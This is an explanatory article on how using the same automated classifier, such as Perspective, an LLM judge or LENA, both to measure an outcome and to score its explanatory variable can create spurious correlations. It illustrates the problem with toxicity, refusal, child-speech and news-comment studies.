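# Using the Same Automated Classifiers to Measure a Behavior and to Explain It

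## How one classifier can supply both a result and its explanation

Researchers who study the safety of language models, the programs behind chatbots, want to know how often a model writes something insulting, how it portrays groups of people, and when it declines a request. One experiment can produce a hundred thousand replies, more than anyone will read, so researchers use software to label them. A scorer is any automated tool that assigns a text a label or a number. It may be a classifier trained on examples, a list of words, or another language model instructed to grade texts (an LLM judge). The standard scorer for toxicity has long been Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it (*Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's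 last day.

Researchers use automated classifiers to measure results and, quite often, the variable they offer as the explanation. When the same classifier measures both, an association between them can come from the classifier.

Suppose a team gives a language model 10,000 prompts from internet forums and collects one reply to each. One classifier rates every prompt and every reply for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets of ratings correlate at 0.4, and the team concludes that toxic prompts cause toxic replies.

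The team may be right, but the same 0.4 could have several other causes. Replies tend to repeat words from the prompt, so a scorer that overrates one of those words will overrate it in both texts. The team may have used the scores to decide which exchanges to keep. The company that built the model may have trained it to avoid whatever this scorer flags. Or perhaps some subjects make both people and models write angrily, in which case the prompts and replies really are toxic, but the prompt's tone has no effect on the reply.

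The construct is the property that a score should capture, which here is toxicity. The reply's rating is the outcome score, because it measures the behavior that the team wants to explain. The prompt's rating is the explanatory score. The gap between construct and score is easy to overlook when two measures look alike. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that bias measures with nearly identical task definitions can capture very different harms.

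### How toxicity, regard and refusal become numbers

Researchers usually use Jigsaw's definition, under which a text is toxic if it is unreasonable, rude or disrespectful and would probably drive people out of a conversation. Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled, gives any short text a score between 0 and 1. Researchers commonly call a text toxic if it scores above some threshold, such as the 0.5 used in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They disagree about what the score means. Welbl and colleagues describe it as a calibrated probability, so a higher score means that a text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more severely toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. They also note that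 annotators could apply the label for rudeness alone, or for a likely departure alone, although the public definition requires both. Poor calibration may leave a correlation intact, but it is more likely to distort a count of texts above 0.5.

Regard is how positively or negatively a text leads readers to see the group or person it mentions. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure because sentiment, a text's general emotional tone, misses social meaning. For example, two popular sentiment tools rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. To measure regard, researchers have a language model complete openings such as "The woman worked as", and a classifier trained on a few hundred hand-labelled sentences labels each completion negative, neutral or positive. The result is how much the share of each label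 differs between groups.

The scorer for refusal is a detector that determines whether a model declined a request. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three common kinds: a search for phrases like "I cannot", a trained classifier, and an LLM judge. Phrase searches can miss refusals or flag too many replies. The one that *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked against human readers was right about 93.0% of the replies it flagged, but it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly those in indirect language. The search patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) flagged more refusals than human readers did, and matched their labels on 80% of replies. The best of seven detectors in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) did better, matching the human label on 95.1% of 2,250 replies, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9%.

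Accurate classifiers can still define refusal differently. For its main label, *Which Words a Model Fears* counts only a sentence in which the assistant itself states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. This excludes warnings but includes refusals followed by the full answer. The LLM judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a broader definition, which counts an on-topic answer to a harmful request as a refusal if it leaves out the actionable details.

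### Four routes to circularity

Under that broader rule, the two scores overlap by definition, which is the most direct way for one classifier to supply both a result and its explanation. A vague answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal, while an equally vague answer to a harmless request would presumably count as compliance. A study using these labels to test whether harmful prompts draw more refusals would find that they do, partly because the labelling rule guarantees it. The rule may be sensible for other purposes, and a more accurate judge would not help, since the judge is already applying the rule correctly. Overlap can also be partial. When Sheng and colleagues had people label the same sentences for sentiment and for regard, the two sets of labels correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how others saw a person and at 0.70 in sentences about occupations. In the first kind of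 sentence, using sentiment to explain regard is close to using a quantity to explain itself.

A second route is shared error, where the outcome score and the explanatory score tend to be wrong together. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, in *Toxic Bias* (2025), found that Perspective gives German text higher toxicity scores. If the invented study mixed English and German conversations, German prompts and their German replies would both score too high, and the two scores would correlate even if the tone of the prompts had no effect on the replies.

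The algebra is short. Write the prompt's score as X = T + e, where T is the prompt's true toxicity and e the scorer's error, and the reply's score as Y = U + f in the same way. Then

cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U) + cov(e, f) + cov(T, f) + cov(e, U).

The team wants to know the first term but can observe only the sum. Suppose that the true toxicity of prompts is unrelated to that of replies, and that the only error in the scores comes from a common cue. This is a feature that moves both scores regardless of true toxicity, such as a group's name that the reply copies from the prompt. If the cue accounts for 30% of the variance of each score, the scores correlate at 0.3.

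Random error does much less harm than systematic error, which is more common in some groups or conditions than in others. As Luijendijk, Page and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing risk of bias*, random error in the explanatory variable pulls an estimated effect towards zero, and random error in the outcome only makes the estimate less precise. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), when a language model has labelled the outcome of a regression, the labelling errors must be uncorrelated with the explanatory variables, the true outcome and any unobserved confounder. These conditions are hard to meet. In the tests of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), cues of prestige alone moved a language model's ratings by 12 to 13 points, and such errors can exaggerate a relationship or reverse it.

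Welbl and colleagues seem to have come across a real instance of this. They prompted a model with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. For 72% of the first set of prompts and 59% of the second, an automatic classifier scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 for toxicity. This looks like evidence that dialect affects how toxic the model's output is, but human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10. The human scores cover only 100 samples per dialect, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, and they measure an average, whereas the automatic figures measure a worst case. A modest true gap therefore remains possible, but the automatic scores are weak evidence for one.

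A scorer can also supply both a result and its explanation when the team uses its scores to choose which texts to analyze. Suppose the team keeps only exchanges in which the prompt or the reply scores above 0.5. Every mild prompt in the sample must then have a toxic reply, so mild prompts will seem to provoke toxic replies even if the two are unrelated. Selecting on the prompt's score alone is less risky, but prompts that the scorer overrates will still be overrepresented in the sample.

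The last way this can happen is when a model's makers used the scorer to train the model or filter its training data. Suppose a company removes every training document that the scorer flags, including harmless ones that mention gay people, and the resulting model mentions gay people less often. The same scorer then gives the model's output lower toxicity scores. The company attributes the drop to removing toxic text, but the scores fell partly because the model makes fewer harmless mentions of gay people.

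Welbl and colleagues filtered training data with Perspective because it matched the automatic evaluation most closely, but they built a separate classifier to filter the model's output so that Perspective would not both filter the output and score it. Human raters confirmed that the interventions reduced toxicity. After the strongest interventions, however, the raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective still rated very toxic to be false positives. This is partly because false positives make up a growing share of all positives as true cases become rare. Further falls in the score are therefore little evidence of a further fall in toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues regard the pattern as general. In their review, 29 papers used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models, and they argue that the evaluation confirms errors introduced by the filter when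 it should reveal them.

### Why this is not ordinary confounding

*Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (Bulbulia, 2024) defines the basic form of confounding as occurring when a treatment and an outcome share a common cause and nobody adjusts for it. The subject of a forum thread could be such a cause in the invented study. A quarrel about a referendum draws angry prompts, and a model may write angrily about referendums even when the prompt is polite. In this case, the scorer correctly rates both the prompts and the replies as toxic, and the correlation between them is real, but it is wrong to conclude that the toxic prompts caused the toxic replies. Luijendijk and colleagues make the same distinction for medical studies, between a factor that influences the true treatment and the true outcome and one that distorts the measurement of both.

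Adjusting for the subject of the thread accounts for the referendum but doesn't correct a scorer that overrates German. Careful human labels would shrink a correlation that came from shared error, but not one that came from confounding. They would also expose a model that had only learned to avoid the scorer's triggers. But people will reproduce the overlap if they follow a rule that includes the prompt's harm in the definition of refusal, and they will reproduce the selection if they read only the texts that a scorer picked out.

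### Two older forms of the problem

Neuroscientists call this kind of selection "double dipping", the use of the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem using brain scans of people who were looking at pictures and judging them. They selected the voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) that responded differently between any two conditions. A simple classifier could then use those voxels to identify, with over 90% accuracy, both the kind of picture a person saw and the judgement the person was making. Random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results, where a sound analysis would have given 50%. This happened because the voxels had been chosen using all the data, including the part set aside for the test. When the test data were left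 out of the selection, accuracy for the judgement dropped to chance, while accuracy for the kind of picture dropped to about 75% and stayed significant. The judgement result was therefore an artefact and the picture result was real but inflated, a difference that could not be seen in the original figures.

The same authors examined all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell in another 20. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because the distortion might be small or the main claims might not depend on the affected analysis.

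Psychologists also have a name for shared error: common method variance, the variation that two measures share because researchers obtained them in the same way. For instance, when researchers ask employees to rate both their boss's supportiveness and their own helpfulness, a cheerful employee rates both highly. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method accounts for 24% of the variance in questionnaire items on average, based on studies that measured several traits by several methods. It also reports that correlations between ratings from the same source were, on average, about 1.6 to 2.5 times as large as those between ratings from different sources, depending on whether the two things rated were good or bad.

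Those ratios vary a great deal, and for some pairs of variables the same-source correlation was smaller. Bias does not explain all of the excess, because two raters see different sides of a person and their disagreement can hide a true relationship. Some psychologists think the problem is exaggerated, and a few have called it an urban legend. The dispute also applies to scorers, except that a study relying on one scorer has in effect a single respondent who rated everything, while a questionnaire study has many respondents with different moods and habits.

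### When one scorer on both sides is legitimate

A researcher can still reasonably use the same scorer twice. Describing change requires a fixed scale, and using a different scorer for each model or year would make the comparison meaningless. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) trained a refusal classifier on replies from one model, Qwen, and applied it unchanged to every other model, because separate classifiers would have meant separate criteria. The paper acknowledges that the classifier may be less sensitive to the way other models phrase a refusal. A fixed scale can therefore show that one model scores higher than another, but this reflects a difference in behavior only if the scorer makes the same mistakes on both.

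The scale must also stay fixed, and Perspective's did not. Jigsaw retrained it over the years, often without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used a later version to rescore the 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, and their ranking changed. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check once the service closes.

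The other legitimate case is a factor that the experimenter assigned. Suppose the team redesigns its study so that a coin toss decides whether each prompt contains an insult. The scorer may still rate the replies, and it may rate the prompts to confirm that it detects the insults. But the explanatory factor is now the coin toss, which shares no errors with the scorer's ratings, and chance spreads the threads' subjects evenly between prompts with and without insults.

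Random assignment protects only the explanatory variable, so the outcome scores can still be biased. If replies quote the insult to object to it, the scorer will rate the quoted words, and the insulted half will score higher even if all its replies are courteous. Medical researchers avoid this kind of bias by not telling the person who assesses the outcome which patients received the treatment. That is not possible here because the quoted insult is in the text being scored, so the team would have to mask quoted insults before scoring or have people read a random sample of replies from both halves.

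## A false correlation in recordings of children and adults

Research on how children learn to talk offers a clear example of shared error, because people can listen to the recordings and note who spoke. A child wears a small recorder in a chest pocket for most of a day. Nobody can label thousands of hours of audio by hand, so software finds each stretch of speech and assigns it to one of four kinds of speaker: the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman or a man. The most common tool is LENA, a commercial system, according to *From data to discovery* (2025), a review of the field's technology. The Voice Type Classifier (VTC) is an open-source alternative.

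Researchers use the resulting counts of speech from adults and other children to measure a child's input, and the counts of the child's own speech to measure output. They then test whether more input goes with more output. Elika Bergelson and colleagues studied 1,001 children on six continents and found that for every 100 adult vocalizations children heard per hour, they produced 27 more themselves, as Medical Xpress reported in *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023). Both counts came from the same classifier, LENA, as Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues point out in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2026). The adult count was the explanatory score, and the child's count was the outcome score.

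### Three correlations from the same clips

Gautheron and colleagues cut 27.6 hours of human-labelled audio into 6,638 clips of 15 seconds. For each clip they had three sets of counts, one from the human labels, one from VTC and one from LENA. They calculated how strongly the counts for different speakers correlated across the clips.

In the human labels, the child's speech and other children's speech were unrelated, with a correlation of -0.01. The correlation was 0.39 in VTC's counts and 0.07 in LENA's. A researcher who had only VTC's counts would have concluded that children talk more when other children are talking around them. They would have trusted the result, because a correlation of 0.39 across 6,638 clips is far too large to be chance. More recordings would have reduced the uncertainty in the estimate without correcting the error.

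The correlations are generally most exaggerated for the pairs of speakers that the classifiers confuse most. Both classifiers most often confuse the child with other children, and women with men. They also confuse children with women more often than with men. VTC assigns more speech to the wrong speaker than LENA does, and it gives higher correlations for every pair. In exchange, LENA misses more speech.

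To see how reliable the human counts were, Gautheron and colleagues compared two people's counts for 61 clips in the 2025 preprint of the same paper. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.89 for the child with the recorder and 0.72 for other children, while VTC and a human scored only 0.39 and 0.49. If the people's mistakes were random, they would reduce a true correlation of 0.39 to about 0.31 (0.39 times the square root of 0.89 × 0.72), which is still well above zero. People also share some habits that this calculation doesn't cover, such as crediting any loud child's voice to the child with the recorder.

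The clips are also not a fair sample of a child's day. About 20 hours were sampled at random, but 6.5 hours came from sections where LENA had found the most conversation, and the people labelling those sections could see LENA's output. This is a mild form of selection by score. It is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between VTC and the human labels on the same clips, but the true correlation over whole days may not be -0.01. The preprint also mentions a newer and much more accurate version, VTC 2.0, and the 0.39 may not apply to it.

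### How misassigned speech creates a correlation

Gautheron and colleagues explain the effect with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. With a perfect classifier, one arrow would run from the child's true speech to the child's count, and another from the other children's true speech to their count. Misassignment adds an arrow from the child's true speech to the other children's count, and one from the other children's true speech to the child's count. The child's true speech is then a common cause of both counts, so the counts rise and fall together even if the children ignore each other. Gautheron and colleagues call such a connection a biasing path because it links two variables without running from the supposed cause to the supposed effect.

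Misassigned speech can produce a positive correlation between the two counts, even though it adds to one what it takes from the other, because the counts differ between clips mainly because people talk more in some clips than in others. Suppose the classifier assigns a tenth of the child's speech to the other children. If the child produces 30 vocalizations instead of 10, the child's count goes up by 18 and the other children's count goes up by 2.

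To calculate the size of the effect, let X and Y be the true counts for two speakers. Suppose they are independent and have the same variance, V, and that the classifier assigns a share a of each speaker's vocalizations to the other. The measured counts are

X* = (1 - a)X + aY

Y* = aX + (1 - a)Y.

Because X and Y are independent, the covariance of the measured counts is 2a(1 - a)V, and each measured count has a variance of ((1 - a)² + a²)V. The measured correlation is therefore

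2a(1 - a) / ((1 - a)² + a²).

| Share assigned to the wrong speaker | Correlation of each count with the truth | False correlation between the two counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.970 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.919 | 0.72 |

A share of about 0.17 would be enough to produce VTC's 0.39. That share is not an estimate of VTC's real error rate, because real confusion is not symmetrical and some women's speech ends up in both of the children's counts.

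The middle column matters because researchers usually validate a classifier by checking each count against human labels. Gautheron and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which LENA's count of the child's vocalizations had an average R² of 0.77 with human counts, a correlation of about 0.88. Researchers in the field generally consider that sufficient. Yet in the table, counts that correlate almost perfectly with the true counts produce a false correlation of 0.22. As the preprint points out, two measures can each be accurate, reliable and valid, and still correlate spuriously with each other.

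If the true correlation is not zero, misassignment raises the measured correlation and can reverse its sign. Suppose children tend to fall silent when others speak, so that the true correlation is -0.2. With a share of 0.2, the measured correlation is about +0.30.

Confusion in one direction is enough to produce the effect. In the documentation for *Speaker confusion model*, the code behind an early version of this work, Gautheron describes the case in which the classifier attributes some of the child's speech to other children. Even a little misclassification can produce a substantial false correlation if the child talks much more than the others. If the child's true count has three times the standard deviation of the other children's, and a tenth of the child's speech is counted as the other children's, the false correlation is 0.29.

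The formula does assume that the classifier misassigns the same share of speech in every clip. If it errs at random on each vocalization, then in some clips it happens to give away more than usual, which lowers one count while raising the other. The covariance is then

a(1 - a) × [(Var(X) - mean(X)) + (Var(Y) - mean(Y))].

This is zero if vocalizations occur independently at a constant rate, because the variance of their count then equals its mean. Real speech comes in bursts, so the variance is larger. With an average of 2 vocalizations per clip, a variance of 6 and a share of 0.2, the false correlation is 0.27 instead of 0.47. Over a whole day, the counts are in the hundreds or thousands and their variance is usually far greater than their mean, so the simpler formula is nearly exact.

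### Studies that rely on such counts

*A year in words* (Perry, Prince and colleagues, 2018) is exposed to this problem because it used LENA to measure both how much each child spoke and how much the child heard from classmates. The researchers recorded 13 children in a Miami preschool classroom about once a week for a year. Within five-minute periods, children spoke more when they heard more speech from classmates, with a regression coefficient of 0.58 on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient fell to 0.17 when the researchers adjusted for overlapping speech, which LENA could not assign to anyone.

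Most of the association disappeared when Perry and colleagues adjusted for overlap, which they did because overlap might reflect imprecision from classroom noise. They considered the association robust because it remained highly significant. Lively periods may produce both more talk from everyone, which would be a real correlation, and more mistakes about who is talking. The adjustment can't separate these effects, and the remaining 0.17 could still include confusion between children.

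One of the explanatory variables in the same regression is the number of conversational turns between the child and adults. By definition, a turn requires the child to speak, so this variable would predict the child's speech even if LENA made no mistakes.

Their analysis of vocabulary is less vulnerable because the vocabulary scores came from teachers' reports, which could not share LENA's errors. Children who heard more from classmates also gained vocabulary faster, but this result depends on 13 children and a regression with six explanatory variables.

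The evidence is also less clear for adults' speech, the input in the study of 1,001 children. When Gautheron and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for misassignment, the estimated link between adults' speech and the child's speech in the same recording hardly changed, and VTC and LENA still gave different estimates of its size. The human labels alone covered too little audio to settle the question. Bergelson and colleagues had raised a different concern, that talkative parents may pass on genes for talkativeness, which would be ordinary confounding. So the finding of 27 extra vocalizations may be right, but misassigned speech is another explanation that the original analysis did not rule out.

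Misassignment can also hide a real effect. Parents of several children have less time for each, and an earlier study of home videos found that children with more than one sibling heard less from their caregivers. VTC's uncorrected counts showed no clear difference. After the correction, the data from both classifiers suggested that children with siblings heard about 20% less adult speech. The classifiers may have hidden this difference by mistaking some of the siblings' speech for adults' speech.

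### The general formula for a common cue

A common cue can create a false correlation between two texts without moving anything from one to the other. Let X and Y now be the true toxicity of a prompt and its reply, and let C be the cue, such as a swear word that appears in both texts (C = 1) or in neither (C = 0). The scores are

X* = X + pC + e

Y* = Y + qC + u.

Here p and q are the amounts by which the cue moves each score beyond what the text's true toxicity justifies, and e and u are the remaining errors. If those remaining errors are unrelated to each other and to everything else, then

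cov(X*, Y*) = cov(X, Y) + pq Var(C) + q cov(X, C) + p cov(Y, C).

Every term after cov(X, Y) is bias.

The term pq Var(C) arises because the cue moves both scores, and it is the only bias if the cue is unrelated to true toxicity. For a cue that is either present or absent, Var(C) is largest when half the exchanges contain it and zero when all of them do. A group's name that occurs in every prompt and reply therefore can't create a correlation by itself, though it may raise the average score.

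The term q cov(X, C) arises when the cue is correlated with the prompt's true toxicity. If truly toxic prompts contain more swear words, and swear words make the scorer overrate replies, then these prompts will tend to have overrated replies. The term p cov(Y, C) is the same effect with the prompt and reply exchanged, where replies that contain the cue are truly more toxic and the cue makes the scorer overrate their prompts.

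The bias can be negative for two reasons. The first is that the cue may raise one score and lower the other, which makes pq negative. Suppose a study uses toxicity to explain regard, and the name of a minority group raises the toxicity score and lowers the regard score even in harmless sentences. It will then look as if toxic texts portray people less favourably. Most researchers would expect this result, so they may be slow to question it.

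The other possibility is that the cue raises both scores but is more common in texts that are truly less toxic. The word "gay" might be such a cue in a collection that includes many supportive forums. If p and q are equal and positive, and the cue has the same covariance with X as with Y, the total bias is negative when that covariance is below -p Var(C)/2.

Misassigned speech fits the same formula. Here C is Y - X, the difference between the two speakers' true counts, with p = a and q = -a. The term pq Var(C) is -2a²V, which is negative because misassigned speech is taken from one count and added to the other. The two remaining terms add aV each, so the sum is 2a(1 - a)V, the same covariance as before. It is positive whenever the classifier assigns some but not all of the speech to the wrong speaker.

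### What carries over to text

In the recordings, the true value of one variable influences the measurement of the other. In text, the more common mechanism is a third factor that influences both measurements. Luijendijk and colleagues include both mechanisms in their definition of systematic measurement error.

Toxicity scorers usually process the prompt and the reply separately, so an insult in the prompt can't count towards the reply's score. The formula for misassigned speech is therefore little help in estimating the size of the bias in a study of text, but the formula for a common cue applies directly. Content from the prompt can still affect the reply's score if the reply quotes the prompt, or if researchers give an LLM judge the whole exchange and ask it to rate only the reply. This is much like the child's speech being counted as other children's.

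The lesson about validation also applies to text. A toxicity classifier may agree well with people on prompts and equally well on replies, but this doesn't show whether its errors on a prompt and on the reply to it tend to occur together. Checking that requires human labels for both texts in the same exchange.

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. A researcher would have seen from the gap between VTC's 0.39 and LENA's 0.07 that something was wrong. But VTC and LENA gave similar figures for how much more speech children with siblings hear from other children, and according to the corrected estimates, both were too low by about half.

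Human labels are a less reliable standard for text than for speech. Listeners sometimes misidentify who spoke in a clip, but there is a correct answer. Whether a reply is toxic depends partly on judgement, and a swear word or a group's name may bias both the human labels and the classifier's.

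## A toxicity classifier as predictor and as outcome in online comments

Both people and Perspective have rated a large set of comments from news sites, so toxicity scores can be tested much as the speech counts were. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, used 448,000 English-language comments from Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw released in 2019. Up to ten people, occasionally more, had judged whether each comment was toxic and whether it disclosed an identity such as race or ethnicity. TeBlunthuis and colleagues treated the majority view as the truth and compared it with the labels Perspective gave the same comments in November 2022.

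The two sets of labels matched on 92% of comments. Accuracy can flatter a classifier when most comments are harmless, because one that never flagged anything would also be right most of the time. Researchers therefore usually report an F1 score as well. It combines precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

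A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1, and the score is low if either precision or recall is low. Perspective scored 0.79, high enough that few researchers would have hesitated to use it.

But Perspective wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often if they disclosed race or ethnicity. The correlation between its errors and disclosure was 0.121. Because errors are rare, this correlation can be small even when the groups differ a lot. With an error rate of 8%, it means that the rate of false flags minus the rate of misses was at least 6.5 percentage points higher in comments that disclosed an identity than in the rest. If only a tenth of the comments disclosed one, the difference was about 11 points.

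### The same labels in two regressions

TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran two regressions, each once with human labels and once with Perspective's. The first used toxicity, the number of likes and the interaction between them to predict whether a comment disclosed an identity. With Perspective's labels, a researcher would have concluded that likes had no direct relationship with disclosure, because toxicity seemed to account for the link between them. The regression with human labels showed that likes did have a direct relationship with disclosure.

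This happened because Perspective's label partly reflects the presence of identity terms. The label therefore carries information about disclosure that true toxicity does not, and the regression attributes to the label an effect that has another source. The analysis is still partly circular even though the outcome is a human label rather than a score.

The second regression treated toxicity as the outcome and likes and disclosure as the explanatory variables. With Perspective's labels, likes had a small negative effect on toxicity, which would suggest that readers rewarded civility. There was no detectable effect with the human labels, and this is unlikely to be due to a lack of data, since the sample had 448,000 comments.

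In a linear regression, errors in the outcome shift each coefficient by exactly the coefficient from regressing those errors on the same explanatory variables. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes and follows this rule only approximately. Likes had a correlation of only 0.007 with Perspective's errors, but in a sample this large, a correlation that weak can produce a statistically significant coefficient.

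The link between errors and likes could be much stronger on a site that uses the classifier for moderation. If the site hides whatever Perspective flags, fewer people see the harmless comments flagged by mistake, and those get fewer likes. A researcher who then scored the comments with Perspective would find that comments rated toxic get fewer likes, partly because the site had hidden them. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback in general terms. They also report that a statistical correction, maximum likelihood adjustment, works in both of their regressions with 10,000 human labels.

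### Where the errors come from

People who write abuse often name the group they are attacking. Words like "gay", "Muslim" and "Jewish" can therefore be more common in the toxic part of a training set than in the harmless part, and a classifier learns to treat these words as evidence of toxicity. Dixon and colleagues described this in 2018. According to *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), they and Borkan and colleagues showed that classifiers wrongly flag harmless comments more often when the comments contain such words.

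Commercial services have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five moderation services, including Perspective, and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also tended to flag counter-speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to object to it.

Dialect is a second source of error, which comes partly from the human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that markers of African-American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's probable dialect, they labelled it offensive significantly less often.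 *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, gave text in African-American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English.

If the Civil Comments annotators had similar biases, the 0.121 measures only the part of Perspective's bias that goes beyond theirs, because an error that Perspective shares with the majority of annotators counts as a correct answer.

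Angry or disgusted language can also mislead a classifier. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested three classifiers on 140 sentences that call a group something like "disgusting" and 140 that object to such statements. At most thresholds, all three flagged the majority of both kinds. The study's score for each classifier is 1 minus its accuracy averaged over all thresholds, so a classifier that cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart scores 0.5. The classifier trained on TweetEval, a dataset of tweets, scored 0.5, and those trained on Civil Comments and an earlier Jigsaw dataset scored 0.41 and 0.40.

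The classifiers differed more when the sentences described groups such as doctors or football players. The classifier trained on Civil Comments scored 0.13 for words of disgust, while the one trained on TweetEval scored 0.36. Their scores for words of anger were almost the same (0.35 and 0.36). The researchers wrote these test sentences themselves, with only ten templates per emotion, so the exact values mean little. But anyone who uses negative sentiment to explain toxicity should expect some classifiers to react to the emotion itself, even when someone is describing an injustice.

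### Do LLM judges make the same mistakes?

The evidence on identity terms is fairly encouraging. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four LLM judges on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences that includes 421 templates repeated for seven groups with only the group's name changed. Each judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95. One judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only these matched sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Most of the original false flags were on reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups.

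But two of the judges missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Their explanations tended to describe the statements as personal dislike. Giving them a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce the gap. In a study that uses a judge's scores as both predictor and outcome, such misses distort the result in the same way as false flags. If a judge underrates both prompts and replies that concern women, p and q in the formula for a common cue are both negative, so their product is positive.

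Wang and Song also came close to measuring shared error directly. HateCheck links some sentences to versions with altered spelling, and whether one judge, Hy4 Preview, was right about one version correlated at 0.55 with whether it was right about the other. A judge that is wrong about a prompt would presumably also be wrong about a reply that repeats most of it. However, the sentences are artificial and all four judges came from Chinese developers, so the effects may differ in size in real conversations or with other models.

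The bias against dialect is clearer. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 short messages of frustration or confrontation, each in both standard American English and African-American English. Of 19 models, 18 were more likely to label the African-American English version toxic, by 9.1 percentage points on average, and all 19 were more likely to label it angry, by 15.3 points. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

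These figures can be used to estimate the size of a false correlation. Suppose a study uses an LLM judge to rate both anger and toxicity, half its texts are in each dialect, and about half the texts receive each label. The formula gives a covariance of 0.153 × 0.091 × 0.25, or 0.0035, and a correlation of about 0.014, which is too small for most studies to detect. The same models were 77.4 percentage points less likely to call a text professional and 68.8 points less likely to call its writer educated when the text was in African-American English. Dialect alone would make those two ratings correlate at 0.53 or more.

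*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score text so that developers can train chatbots on human preferences. The reward models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting those preferences for texts in African-American English. A dialect bias can therefore affect a chatbot during training and then affect the study again through the judge.

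Offensive words are another common cue. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave eleven models harmless comments from Civil Comments, and every model wrongly flagged more of those that contained offensive terms. Yet about half of GPT-4o's false flags were on comments without any, so a researcher who adjusted for swear words would miss much of the error. The study also has a mild form of the shared-classifier problem, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide which comments contained offensive terms. A comment that GPT-4o-mini misreads as offensive is one that GPT-4o may misread as toxic. The pattern also appeared in models from other companies, such as Claude and Mistral, so shared error is unlikely to explain all of it.

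### One scorer for the prompt and the reply

Neither regression on the news comments uses Perspective's labels as both predictor and outcome. Suppose a study did use one classifier for both. Suppose also that 10% of prompts and 10% of replies are truly toxic, and that a toxic prompt does not make a toxic reply any more likely. Half the pairs name a group in both texts, and the other half name one in neither. The classifier catches 90% of toxic texts, but it wrongly flags 30% of harmless texts that name a group and 5% of other harmless texts.

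In pairs that name a group, the scorer flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% of prompts and the same share of replies. In the other pairs, it flags 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of each.

| Pairs | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged after a flagged prompt | Replies flagged after an unflagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a group | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Name no group | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| All | 24.8% | 29.9% | 23.1% |

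Within each half, the scorer flags replies at the same rate whether or not the prompt was flagged. Across all pairs, it flags 30% of replies to flagged prompts and 23% of replies to unflagged ones, because 73% of flagged prompts name a group, compared with 43% of unflagged ones. Replies to flagged prompts are therefore more likely to name a group, and the scorer flags such replies more often. With 10,000 pairs, chance would produce a gap of 7 points or more less than once in a billion studies.

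The gap corresponds to a correlation of 0.07. To produce a correlation of 0.4 in this way, the scorer would have to wrongly flag about 69% of harmless texts that name a group and none of the others. A single cue could therefore plausibly explain a weak association, but it is unlikely to explain a strong one unless the scorer is very bad.
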